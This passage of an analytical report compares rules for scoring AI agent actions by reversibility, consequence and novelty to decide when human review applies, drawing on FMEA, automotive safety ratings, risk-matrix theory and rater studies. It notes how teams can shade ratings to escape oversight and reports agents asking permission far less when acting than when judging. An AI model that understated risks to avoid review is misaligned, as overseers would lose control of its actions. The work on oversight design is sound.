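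Barsalou simulated 10,000 sets of ratings to test whether the table reduces engineers' work. The table gave 3,199 sets a high priority and 5,275 a high or medium one, while 5,141 had a product of at least 100. The workload therefore falls only if a team ignores medium priorities. The two methods also select different sets, as the table gave a low priority to 625 sets with products of 100 or more and a high priority to 249 with products below 100. Real ratings are unlikely to be spread evenly from 1 to 10, as the simulated ones were, and Barsalou warns against using a cut-off of 100 in practice.

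The table also has critics. It has five bands each for severity and occurrence but only four for detection. In *Improvement of the Risk Assessment System Based on the FMEA Action Priority*, Panyukov, Nenashev and colleagues (2024) propose two replacements with the same number of categories for all three.

One of Krisper's objections to the older method, which also bears on the new one, is that better detection lowers the score without making the hazard any less severe. This is only partly fair, since a check that catches a faulty brake before the car leaves the factory does reduce the expected harm. The new table also limits the problem, because a failure with severity 9 or 10 and occurrence 6 or more gets a high priority however good detection is.

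Krisper also objects that the severity scale combines four different things: annoyance, loss of secondary functions, loss of primary functions and danger to people. This matters more when severity has the most influence. The consequence rating for agents has the same problem if it puts lost money, leaked data and annoyed customers on one scale.

An organisation that copied the table for its agents would need to be careful with the bottom row, where an occurrence rating of 1 makes the priority low even if the severity is 10. In an FMEA, an occurrence rating of 1 can mean that the cause of the failure cannot arise, but a novelty rating of 1 means only that the agent has done the job many times. If novelty replaced occurrence, a routine job that deleted the only copy of old customer records would get the lowest priority.

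## Under what assumptions is each rule correct?

The rules assign different oversight levels to the same seven actions. We can't tell from the grades alone which rule is right, because a 3 on an ordinal scale could stand for almost any quantity. If each grade stands for a definite amount, we can calculate each action's expected loss and compare it with the oversight level each rule assigns.

### An expected-loss model

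Each rating can supply one part of an action's expected loss. Novelty stands for the chance that the agent gets the action wrong, consequence for the harm before any of it is undone, and reversibility for the share of that harm that nobody can undo.

| Grade | Novelty: chance of an error | Consequence: harm from an error | Reversibility: unrecoverable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | $100 | 0.1% |
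| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | 1% |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | $10,000 | 10% |
| 4 | 1 in 10 | $100,000 | 100% |

The numbers are illustrative, and a real organisation would need its own. With these, messaging a customer list with an unfamiliar tool (case G) has an expected loss of 1/10 × $1,000 × 100% = $100. For any profile (r, c, n), the loss in dollars is

10^(n − 5) × 10^(c + 1) × 10^(r − 4) = 10^(r + c + n − 8).

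The base-10 logarithm of the loss is therefore the sum of the ratings minus 8, so one more point on any rating multiplies the loss by ten.

| Case | Action | Profile | Expected loss | Max rule | Sum rule | Consequence ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Edit a version-controlled file | (1,1,1) | $0.00001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Send a $20 refund | (4,1,1) | $0.01 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| C | Change a production traffic setting | (1,4,1) | $0.01 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
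| D | Try a new tool in a sandbox | (1,1,4) | $0.01 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| E | Delete the only copy of old records | (4,4,1) | $10 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| F | Move customer accounts to a new system | (3,3,3) | $10 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| G | Message a customer list with an unfamiliar tool | (4,2,4) | $100 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The max rule puts the refund above the account migration, although the migration's expected loss is 1,000 times larger. The max rule's top level covers losses from 1 cent to $10,000. The lexicographic rule gives G only a sampled review, although G has the largest loss of the seven, and it sends the 1-cent traffic change to a person.

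The sum rule gets the order right only because each grade in the model multiplies the expected loss by ten. Suppose instead that the agent gets routine actions wrong once in 100 tries, and each novelty grade only doubles that rate. The expected loss is then $1,000 for E, $80 for G and $40 for F, but the sum rule still ranks G above E. To rank actions by expected loss, the rule should weight each dimension by the logarithm of the factor by which one grade multiplies the loss. Novelty would need a weight of about 0.3 if the other two dimensions each have a weight of 1. If the steps within a dimension are unequal, no single weight is right, and the organisation has to give each grade its own number of points.

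The chance of error is the hardest of the three to establish. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a proposal for testing software that reads financial documents, cites a rule of thumb for rare errors. If n independent trials produce no error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. An organisation would need about 30,000 error-free runs to show that an action belongs in the model's lowest novelty grade. After 300 error-free runs of the record deletion, the error rate could still be 1%, which would make the expected loss $1,000 instead of $10.

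Multiplying averages can also understate the expected loss if the worst mistakes are the hardest to undo. Suppose half the possible mistakes in the account migration cost $200 and are fully recoverable, while the other half cost $19,800 and leave 20% of that unrecovered. The average harm is $10,000 and the average unrecoverable share is 10%, as in the model. But the average unrecovered loss per mistake is $1,980, not $1,000, so F's expected loss is almost $20.

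### When the highest rating is enough

The max rule suits ratings that describe separate harms. For example, an action might leak data, corrupt records and interrupt a service, with grades 1 to 4 standing for expected losses of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000 from each harm. These losses add up instead of multiplying. An action graded 4, 1 and 1 has a total expected loss of $10,020, while one graded 3, 3 and 3 has $3,000, so the max rule correctly ranks the first higher.

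The total of d losses is at least the largest loss and at most d times the largest. If each grade stands for a loss ten times larger than the grade below, the total's grade lies between the highest grade and the highest grade plus log₁₀ d. With three dimensions, the two differ by less than half a grade, so the highest grade is a good summary of the total.

The approximation gets worse with more dimensions or smaller steps between grades. With twelve dimensions, as in the TrustX framework, twelve 2s add up to $1,200, slightly more than the $1,110 from one 3 and eleven 1s. If each grade only doubles the loss, three 3s outweigh a 4 and two 1s, by 24 to 20. One higher grade is sure to outweigh any number of lower ones only if each grade multiplies the loss by at least the number of dimensions.

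NIST's three security ratings roughly fit this description, but the three agent ratings do not. The max rule is still useful within the consequence rating, since lost money, leaked data and injured people are separate harms. It can also help when one action has several possible outcomes. A faulty deletion might lose a few records fairly often and the whole archive very rarely, and a rater who can give only one consequence grade has to choose between them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes the same difficulty with a fire, which may harm nobody or kill several people.

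Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, solve this problem for weather warnings. In their example for Sydney, a forecaster estimates the chance of at least 100 mm of rain in a day, at least 150 mm and at least 200 mm, then looks up a warning level for each threshold and issues the highest. The thresholds overlap because exclusive categories can hide a higher overall risk. If the categories were exclusive and warnings started at a 10% chance, a forecast of 9% each for moderate, severe and extreme rain would trigger no warning, despite a 27% chance of at least moderate rain, while a forecast of 11% for moderate rain and nothing worse would trigger one. For the deletion, the thresholds could be losses of at least $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000.

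### When one dimension can decide

Ranking consequence first is correct when moving up one consequence grade changes the loss more than reversibility and novelty can together. The model is far from meeting this condition, since one consequence grade multiplies the loss by ten, while the other two ratings together can change it by a factor of a million.

The condition is much easier to meet for an agent with a narrow job. If an agent only sends refunds, all its actions are irreversible and nearly all are routine. Its error rate might vary by a factor of two between refunds, so a tenfold difference in the amount matters more than the difference in error rate. A simple threshold on the refund amount therefore works well, but it would work badly for an agent that also edits files, tries new tools and changes live settings.

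Ranking by consequence alone can also come close to the right order when the ratings are correlated. In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that take 20 actions per task and compared ways of choosing which actions to run unchecked. They ranked the actions by estimated chance of failure, by estimated consequence and by the product of the two. Averaged over different shares of unchecked actions, the mean loss per unchecked action was 0.0105 when ranking by chance of failure, 0.0059 by consequence and 0.0053 by the product, on a scale where the worst possible loss is 1.

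The product therefore halved the loss compared with ranking by the chance of failure, but it improved on consequence alone by only 10%. One likely reason is that the simulated irreversible actions also had the highest consequences, between 0.55 and 1, while read-only actions mostly had consequences between 0.02 and 0.20. Cases like the small refund and the severe but reversible traffic change were rare by design.

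### When a check is worth its cost

Expected loss puts actions in order, but it does not show where human approval should start. That also depends on what a review costs and how many errors it catches. A review pays if

catch rate × expected loss > cost of the review.

Zhang and colleagues derive this condition for agents' tool calls. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* has an equivalent version, in which review is worthwhile only if its cost plus the loss from the errors it misses is less than the loss without review.

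Suppose a review costs $2. A reasonably attentive reviewer might catch 50% of errors, but paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands in a study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

| Case | Expected loss | Saving at a 50% catch rate | Saving at a 13.6% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, deletion | $10 | $5.00 (pays) | $1.36 (does not pay) |
| F, account migration | $10 | $5.00 (pays) | $1.36 (does not pay) |
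| G, customer message | $100 | $50.00 (pays) | $13.60 (pays) |

The break-even loss is $4 with the better reviewer and about $14.70 with the worse one. The sum rule should therefore require human approval starting at a total of 9 with the better reviewer and 10 with the worse one. Even a perfect reviewer would save only 1 cent on the refund.

A person also has to be better than the next cheapest check. Zhang and colleagues assume that automated verification stops 58% of errors and human approval stops 96%. If verification costs 5 cents and approval costs $2, stopping the additional 38% of errors is worth the extra $1.95 once the expected loss exceeds about $5. That would justify approval for E, F and G. But a reviewer who catches only 50% of errors would be worse than the automated check at any expected loss, because they would catch fewer errors and cost more.

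The simulation's results also depend on those assumed catch rates. Zhang and colleagues use reversibility to decide which checks are possible, whereas the model above uses it to scale the loss. A reversible change can go to a sandbox and an irreversible one to a person. With this matching, 7.0% of simulated tasks had a serious harmful side effect, compared with 15.5% when they allowed only verification and used the same amount of computing. The gap depends on sandboxes and approvals working much better than verification, which they assumed but did not measure. When they halved the effectiveness of every check, the rate with matching rose from 7.0% to 21.0%.

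The break-even condition treats each action separately, but an unnoticed error can spoil later actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a simple model of this, in which the expected harm h of an unreviewed action grows with the share of actions that nobody reviews. If a is that share, k the cost of a review and β the strength of the effect, the best share is

a* = (k − h) / (2βh),

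as long as the result is between 0 and 1. Without the effect, the answer is all or nothing. An organisation should review every action if h is greater than k, and none otherwise. With it, some reviews may pay even though h is less than k. In one example, h is a third of k, and the best policy is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed.

The text's conclusion that full autonomy is not worthwhile in such cases is too strong. Under the text's formula, full autonomy is still best for that agent unless leaving every action unreviewed would more than double the harm from each. For the refunds, where the expected loss is 1 cent and a review costs $2, leaving them all unreviewed would have to make each refund about 100 times as harmful before reviewing any of them was worthwhile.

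### Equal losses, unequal worst cases

The deletion and the account migration both have an expected loss of $10. An error in the deletion costs $100,000 and happens once in 10,000 times, while an error in the migration leaves an unrecoverable loss of $1,000 and happens once in 100 times. A large company may be indifferent between the two risks, but a single deletion error could bankrupt a small one.

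A standard way to model this risk aversion is to value wealth by its logarithm, so that each further dollar lost matters more than the one before. A company with $110,000 would pay about $26 to remove the risk from the deletion but only about $10 to remove the risk from the migration. The $2 review with a catch rate of 13.6% would be worth its price for E but still not for F. For a company with $100 million, removing either risk would again be worth about $10.

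The max rule and the consequence-first ranking both put E above F, as a risk-averse company would want. But the max rule also puts the refund above F, which risk aversion can't justify, because F's possible loss is both larger ($1,000 rather than $20) and more likely. A weighted sum can do better. If the company judges actions by their expected squared loss, a crude measure that penalises large losses, the right score is 2r + 2c + n, which gives 17 for E, 16 for G and 15 for F.

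### Waiting to learn

*Metis AI* (2026) objects more broadly that expected value underweights irreversible actions because it treats a decision as a one-off calculation. One of its examples is a single keystroke that executes a $500 million trade. The model above already includes the unrecoverable loss, but it leaves out the option of acting later with better information.

Economists have studied this since Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers whether to develop a wilderness area without knowing how much people will value it later. Development is permanent, but preserved land can still be developed later. Calculations that ignore future learning therefore leave out part of the value of preservation, now called quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment,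 and notes that it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

Suppose, for example, that the customer message in case G earns $300 if it is right and costs $1,000 if it is wrong, and that it has a 10% chance of being wrong. Sending it now is worth 0.9 × $300 − 0.1 × $1,000 = $170 on average, so sending it is better if the choice is now or never. But another team is using the same tool today, and by tomorrow that team's experience will reveal 80% of the possible errors. If a day's delay costs $20, waiting is worth $270 − $20 − $20 = $230 on average, where the second $20 is the expected loss from errors that remain hidden.

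If the company could recall the message almost completely, sending it now would be worth about $270 and waiting about $250, so it should go out today. It should also go out today if the company would learn nothing by waiting, because waiting would then be worth only $150. Irreversibility is a reason to wait only if the company might learn something in the meantime. The sum rule misses this interaction because it adds three points for an irreversible action compared with a reversible one, whether or not anyone will know more tomorrow.

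Arrow and Fisher showed, without assuming risk aversion, that expected value can handle irreversibility if the calculation includes later decisions. The fault that *Metis AI* identifies therefore comes from leaving those decisions out. As Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value*, Arrow and Fisher's 1974 analysis also assumed that information arrives with time, whatever the decision. But an agent often learns about a new tool only by using it, as in the sandbox trial, and in those cases waiting provides no information. Nor does a pause for human approval, if the reviewer clicks a button without finding anything out.

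### A test for any scoring formula

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook on decision analysis gives a general condition for when a sum can represent someone's preferences. A group of dimensions is preferentially independent of the rest if the grades on the other dimensions don't affect how the person ranks combinations of grades within the group. If this is true of every group, and some technical conditions are met, an additive score can rank the options in the person's order of preference. The score can give each grade any number of points, so the condition covers far more than sums of the raw ratings.

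Expected loss passes this test, since multiplying two losses by the same chance of error cannot change which is larger. Option value can fail it if, for example, a manager worries more about the routine traffic change (1,4,1) than about the routine refund (4,1,1), but reverses that ranking for actions the agent has never tried. The manager then worries more about (4,1,4) than about (1,4,4), because the company can undo (1,4,4) if it goes wrong. The novelty points are the same on both sides of each comparison, so they cancel. The first ranking requires the reversibility and consequence points for (1,4) to exceed those for (4,1), and the second requires the opposite, so no additive score can match both rankings, whatever its weights.

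An organisation can check for this by asking its managers to rank a few pairs of actions at low novelty and again at high novelty. The zeros in the car industry's table also violate the condition, because exposure and controllability don't matter when nobody can be injured.

Passing the test guarantees only that the scores put actions in the right order. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) criticises papers that justify an additive score by preferential independence without mentioning the assumptions about strength of preference that they also need. In the expected-loss model, going from 3 to 4 points adds less than a hundredth of a cent to the loss, while going from 9 to 10 adds $90. The order is enough to decide which actions to review first, but an organisation needs to know the size of the losses to decide how much to spend on reviews.

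### Cox's theorems and the replies

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined how well the coloured tables known as risk matrices can match a risk defined as probability times consequence. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the theorems for a table whose two axes run from 0 to 1, with red as the top category and green as the bottom one. Cox's three requirements are:

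- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** a small increase in both probability and consequence cannot take a risk straight from green to red.
- **Consistent colouring:** equal risks get the same colour, as far as a grid allows, at least in the red and green categories.

Weak consistency alone implies that a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. If they did share an edge, a curve of equal risk would cross it, because these curves slope downward and the edge is horizontal or vertical. The green cell would then contain points just above the curve, which are riskier than points just below it in the red cell. Weak consistency also rules out red cells in the left column and the bottom row, because those cells contain risks close to zero.

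Together, the three requirements force the left column and bottom row to be green and allow no red cells in the second column or the second row from the bottom. A four-by-four table with three colours can then have only one pattern, with seven green cells, four red cells in the top right corner and five yellow cells between them.

The max rule violates weak consistency on such axes. It gives the top level to any action with a probability grade of 4, including one with a probability of 0.9 and a consequence of 0.001. That action's risk is 0.0009, which is lower than the 0.04 risk of an action in the lowest cell with a probability and a consequence of 0.2 each.

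But the ban on red in the left column and bottom row assumes that the axes start at zero. Levine (2012) argues in *Improving risk matrices* that logarithmic axes remove some limitations of risk matrices and can better separate hazards whose risks differ enormously. The UK Ministry of Defence explains that neighbouring bands on numerical scales typically differ by a factor of ten. With such bands, lines of equal risk run diagonally across the table, as they do when the ratings are added.

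Suppose each grade in the expected-loss model covers a tenfold band that ends at the number in the table. The sum rule then satisfies weak consistency, because losses are at most a tenth of a cent in its bottom level and at least 10 cents in its top level. The max rule barely satisfies it, and only because its bottom level contains a single profile. The consequence-first ranking violates it, because its bottom level includes (4,1,4), with losses of up to $10, while its top level includes the traffic change, with a loss of at most 1 cent.

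Grades are still coarse on logarithmic scales. The Ministry of Defence notes that with two ratings, the risk within one cell can vary by a factor of 100. With three ratings, the factor is 1,000, so a higher total guarantees a higher loss only if the totals differ by at least three points. Of the 2,016 possible pairs of profiles, 756 (37.5%) differ by that much. Cox's figure for typical matrices is lower, at less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

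Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's warning about negatively correlated ratings on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data and logarithmic scales. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81. Even so, every infection the matrix classed as medium-risk had a higher risk than every one it classed as low-risk. However, risks within the low-risk class varied 1,000-fold.

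Vatanpour and colleagues could produce an error only by adding data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. Two invented infections with risks of 0.21 and 0.5 were then rated medium, while the TT virus, with an observed risk of 3, was rated low. The fault seems to be in how the matrix was coloured, not in its scales. If the frequency and severity categories are numbered from 1 upwards and added, the TT virus scores 7 and each invented infection scores 6, which is the right order. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them.

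Logarithmic scales also work only if raters understand them. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* cites a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with linear scales, but only 56% did so when both scales were logarithmic. A rater who thinks a consequence grade of 4 is slightly worse than a 3, when it stands for ten times the harm, may not choose carefully between them.

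## How much do rating errors and incentives change the result?

Every comparison of the rules so far has assumed that the ratings are correct. But raters make mistakes, and the rules differ in how often a mistake changes the oversight level.

The max rule tends to set the level too high when ratings are noisy, even if each rating is right on average, because it uses the highest one. For example, the account migration (F) has the profile (3,3,3). Suppose each rating independently has a 10% chance of being one grade too high and a 10% chance of being one grade too low. The level rises to 4 if at least one rating is too high, which has a chance of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. It falls only if all three are too low, which has a chance of 0.1³ = 0.1%.

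Under the sum rule, errors can cancel. F's total of 9 is at the top of the band for level 3, so a net error of one point upwards raises the level (a 22.0% chance), but it takes a net error of at least two points downwards to lower it (2.5%). This lean towards caution depends on F's position in the band. A profile of (3,3,2) totals 8, at the bottom of the same band, so its level has a 2.5% chance of rising and a 22.0% chance of falling. If the organisation ranks consequence first and uses four equal groups, only an error in the consequence rating can change the level, so the chance is 10% each way for both profiles.

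The next table gives the chances for all seven cases. A grade of 1 can only be misjudged upwards and a grade of 4 only downwards. "Too high" and "too low" are relative to the level the same rule would give the correct profile, and that level may itself be a poor choice.

| Case | Profile | Max rule: too high / too low | Sum rule: too high / too low | Consequence first: too high / too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
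| A, file edit | (1,1,1) | 27.1% / 0 | 0.1% / 0 | 10% / 0 |
| B, refund | (4,1,1) | 0 / 10% | 0.9% / 8.1% | 10% / 0 |
| C, traffic setting | (1,4,1) | 0 / 10% | 0.9% / 8.1% | 0 / 10% |
| D, sandbox trial | (1,1,4) | 0 / 10% | 0.9% / 8.1% | 10% / 0 |
| E, deletion | (4,4,1) | 0 / 1% | 8.1% / 0.9% | 0 / 10% |
| F, account migration | (3,3,3) | 27.1% / 0.1% | 22.0% / 2.5% | 10% / 10% |
| G, customer message | (4,2,4) | 0 / 1% | 0 / 25.3% | 10% / 10% |

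The max rule does worst on the file edit, mistakenly sending more than a quarter of such edits to sampled review. This error may matter most in practice if most of an agent's actions are this harmless. The sum rule almost never makes it, because the edit's total can rise by two points and stay in the lowest band. The sum rule does much worse on the customer message, which only just reaches level 4 and loses its human reviewer a quarter of the time. Under the max rule, the message loses that reviewer 1% of the time, because the rater would have to underrate both of its ratings of 4.

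In the car industry's table, each ASIL from A to C covers a single total, so any net error in the ratings changes the level. For an event rated S2, E3 and C2, the same error rates give a 22% chance that the level is too high and a 22% chance that it is too low.

Adding dimensions makes the max rule more sensitive to overrating. If a system's true grade is 2 on all twelve dimensions of a three-grade form, and the rater has a 5% chance of overrating each one, the chance of at least one mistaken 3, which would put the system in the top tier, is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. If the grades were averaged instead, with a cut-off of 2.5 for the top tier, the rater would have to overrate at least six dimensions to make the same mistake, which would happen for about one such system in 90,000. The max rule can also place a system too low when it has only one top grade and the rater misses it, as seems to have happened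 with transaction agents in the TrustX framework.

These figures assume independent errors. If a single rater is too optimistic about all three of F's dimensions at once 10% of the time, and too nervous about all three another 10%, each of the three rules sets oversight too low 10% of the time and too high 10% of the time. Using a different rater for each dimension makes errors more independent, which makes the sum rule more accurate and the max rule less accurate on a profile like (1,1,1).

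### How often do raters disagree?

An error rate of 10% each way implies fairly good agreement, since two such raters would give the same grade 66% of the time and be within one grade of each other 98% of the time. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 60.0% of 30 ratings and to within one level on 96.7%. An error rate of about 12% each way would produce almost exactly those figures. This suggests that one-grade errors are the right kind to model, although the sample is small and the assessors rated security controls rather than agent actions.

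Most of the disagreements were about safeguards that were described in the documentation but that the assessors could not inspect. For example, a project might say that it scans for vulnerabilities but have no automated step that enforces the scan. Raters of agent actions will have the same problem whenever a team says it can roll back an action but nobody has tested the rollback.

Errors in reversibility ratings may also lean one way. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools from the registry that Waghmare and Sufi had drafted, and assigned a class to 148, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of these ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The draft had put 31 of the sampled tools in the class for exact restoration, and the review put two there. Waghmare and Sufi rightly do not present this as independent agreement, since a coauthor did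 the review with an AI system's help. The differences arose from questions such as whether outsiders might see the change, who can carry out the recovery, and whether a possible failure counts. Answering any of these differently changes the ratings of a whole group of tools at once, so averaging over more raters would not remove the error if they all followed the same convention.

Waghmare and Sufi also compared their registry with classes derived from the safety hints that developers attach to their tools. The two differed for 118 of 481 tools. For 61 of those, the difference changed whether the agent would need approval. The hint-based classes required approval for 41 tools where the registry did not, and the registry required it for the other 20.

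Krisper describes people's tendency to avoid the ends of a scale, which would bias ratings in the opposite direction. If a rater reluctant to give a 4 scores an action (3,1,1) instead of (4,1,1), the action no longer gets a human reviewer under the max rule.

Other studies ask people for an overall judgement instead of separate ratings. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents act under risk, had three people label whether actions were safe. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, had three computer-science students decide what an agent should do in 156 short scenarios on subjects such as files, purchases and messages. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, had three annotators mark where someone should have stepped in during one 56-action run of a coding agent. All three studies report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly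 and 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance.

| Question | Items | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Is this action safe? (*AURA-Eval*) | 84 | 0.759 |
| Should the agent act, or do something else? (Pochampally) | 156 | 0.543 |
| Should it act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse? (Pochampally) | 156 | 0.437 |
| Should someone step in at this point? (Modgil) | 56 | 0.047 |

The studies used different people and material, so the order is only suggestive. Modgil's figure comes from a single run in which interventions were meant to be rare, and alpha can be low in such cases even when people mostly agree. Still, no action was flagged by all three annotators, and one of them had to redo the task after marking 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification.

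Agreement was much better in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), where eight people from universities and industry rated threats to a protocol for payments by agents. For each threat, they filled in 21 narrow items, such as how much access an attacker needs and whether the agent uses tools. The researchers, not the raters, then calculated the overall score with an early version of OWASP's formula, which averaged a severity score and a sum of agent factors. The resulting severity band matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 ratings. The narrow items probably helped, and so did the arithmetic, because an error on one item barely changes an average and the bands are wide. But this measures consistency, not accuracy, since all nine raters, including the original one, could have followed the same instructions and reached the same wrong band.

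### Language models as raters

An organisation with thousands of kinds of action to rate may want a language model to do it. *SAFARI* tested models on a similar task in the car industry, using 3,000 anonymised cases from industrial hazard analyses. Every case involves the same malfunction, a vehicle producing drive force when it should not, but the road, weather, speeds and surrounding traffic vary. Certified safety engineers produced the original analyses in workshops. Two engineers then reviewed each case independently and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. Because they were reviewing existing analyses, the two engineers may have agreed more often than they would have if they had started from scratch.

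The nine models were GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek-V4, two sizes of Qwen3.5 (397B and 122B), Gemini-3.5-Flash, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.1. Each model graded severity, exposure and controllability for 1,000 test cases, and the standard table converted the grades into an ASIL. The models saw three solved examples with each case. In a second round, they also wrote out their reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting).

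The main measure is macro-F1. For each class, precision is the share of the model's answers in that class that are right, and recall is the share of the true members that the model finds. F1 combines the two as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Suppose 60% of cases have no ASIL and the rest are A, B or C. A model that always answers "no ASIL" is right 60% of the time. Its F1 is 0.75 for that class and 0 for the other three, for a macro-F1 of about 0.19.

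The best macro-F1 for the ASIL was 0.261, from GPT-5.5 without written reasoning. The best scores for the three ratings were 0.514 for severity, 0.318 for exposure and 0.216 for controllability. A short set of hand-written rules, such as giving S3 whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, scored 0.171 for the ASIL and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

Asking for written reasoning made the most dangerous error more common. Across the nine models, 41.0% of hazards with a true ASIL of A, B or C were wrongly given no ASIL, up from 14.9% without the reasoning. For C, the highest level in the data, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. But the smaller Qwen model's accuracy rose from 23.7% to 53.3%, probably because many cases really have no ASIL. An organisation that looked only at accuracy might therefore ask for reasoning and miss more of its serious hazards.

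Other errors made the rating too high. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing down from 40 km/h. The engineers rated it S3, E4 and C1, which is ASIL B. A model matched their severity and exposure grades but chose C3, apparently because it gave too little weight to the distance left for braking, and this raised the result to ASIL D. Under a max rule, the mistake would not have changed the result, because S3 and E4 are already the top grades on their scales.

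*SAFARI* is a good reason not to accept a model's ratings just because its explanations sound sensible. An organisation should test the model on actions that its own staff have rated, and count the errors separately for each grade and for ratings that are too high or too low. The study is much weaker evidence of how often a model would misjudge a refund or a deletion, because it covers only one malfunction and controllability depends on speeds and distances that have no counterpart in office software. The engineers may also have followed conventions that three examples cannot convey, and the researchers did not train any of the models on the 1,600 cases they had set aside for training.

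Pochampally's experiments are closer to agent actions. Ten models, including newer ones such as the GPT-5.6 family and Claude Opus 4.8, were given the same 156 scenarios. Some scenarios were paired and meant to differ in only one feature, such as whether a deleted file goes to the trash or is permanently erased. Making the action irreversible reduced how often the models chose to act by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65.0 points. These ranges are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs also changed something else. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the human annotators more often than any other model, but raising the stakes did not change how often it chose to act.

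Asking the question in five equivalent formats also changed how often models chose to act, by between 4.2 points (Claude Opus 4.8) and 52.5 points (GPT-OSS-20B). But when a written policy determined the right answer, the three models Pochampally tested this way were 97.3% to 100% accurate. This suggests having the model grade each dimension against written definitions, then combining the grades, which is the easy part, with a fixed rule in software.

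An organisation also should not rely on the agent to decide when to ask. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of cases when it judged a proposed action, but it asked the user a question in only 4.2% of runs when it had to do the task with tools. All ten models asked less when acting than when judging, though the cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways.

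### Who gains from a lower rating?

The person who rates an action often belongs to the team that the oversight will burden. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, write that the car industry is "always driven towards lower ASIL values" to keep development costs down, and that this bias can make ratings inconsistent. One of the costs they mention is a test that compares the software with the model it came from, which the standard highly recommends only at ASIL C and D. They state the bias without measuring it, and *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* makes the same point by quoting them, so it adds no independent evidence. The bias is plausible, given Krisper's estimate that going from ASIL D to C halves the development effort. A team that wants its agent to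 work overnight without waiting for approvals has a similar motive to choose lower ratings.

How much a team can gain by lowering a rating by one grade depends on the rule. For each rule, the table shows how many profiles need human approval and how many of those would no longer need it if one rating were lowered by one grade.

| Rule | Profiles at level 4 | Released by one shaded rating | Rating the team has to shade |
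|---|---|---|---|
| Max rule | 37 | 27 | The only 4 |
| Sum rule | 10 | 6 | Any of the three |
| Consequence ranked first | 16 | 16 | Consequence |
| Gate on irreversibility, then consequence | 28 | 24 | Reversibility or consequence, whichever is the only 4 |

Under the max rule, shading the highest rating lowers the result unless another rating is equally high. To lower the result for the customer message (G), a team would have to shade both reversibility and novelty, and it would be plainly false to claim that someone can unsend the messages. Under the sum rule, the team can shade whichever rating is easiest to argue about. Describing the tool as having "few close precedents" instead of as "never tried" lowers the total from 10 to 9.

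It takes two overly lenient grades to move the deletion (E) from an automated check to sampled review under the sum rule, and two to remove the human reviewer under the max rule. If consequence is ranked first, one is enough, although an auditor then knows which rating to examine.

Under the gate, teams gain the most from understating a single rating. If a team changes the refund's reversibility from 4 to 3 because customers sometimes return money when asked, the refund goes from requiring human approval to only being logged. Under the max rule, it would still get an automated check. This hardly matters for a $20 refund, but under the gate the same change would have the same effect on any irreversible action with a trivial consequence rating, including one the agent has never tried.

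ISO 26262 tells engineers to choose the higher grade whenever there is reasonable doubt. This counters the pressure to underrate, but it leads to a lot of unnecessary oversight under a max rule. If raters overrate each of the file edit's dimensions 20% of the time and never underrate, the edit gets more than a log entry 48.8% of the time under the max rule and 0.8% of the time under the sum rule.

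Khastgir and colleagues tried to make ratings more consistent by giving functional-safety experts written rules for grading severity and controllability in a workshop, then revising the rules based on the results. They report less variation between raters, but warn that gaps in the rules let subjective judgement back in. They rejected having a second team repeat each analysis as too slow and costly for car makers. An organisation using AI agents could re-rate a sample instead, concentrating on profiles one grade below a cut-off, where grades lowered to avoid stricter oversight would show up.

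Written rules make it harder to skew a rating without being noticed, but they do not ensure that the rating is accurate. Khastgir and colleagues cite a review of risk analyses which argues that prescribing a method makes results more consistent without making them accurate. A rule that grades every email 4 for reversibility would produce perfect agreement, but it would give a corrected meeting time the same grade as a leaked medical history.

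## What does too much oversight cost?

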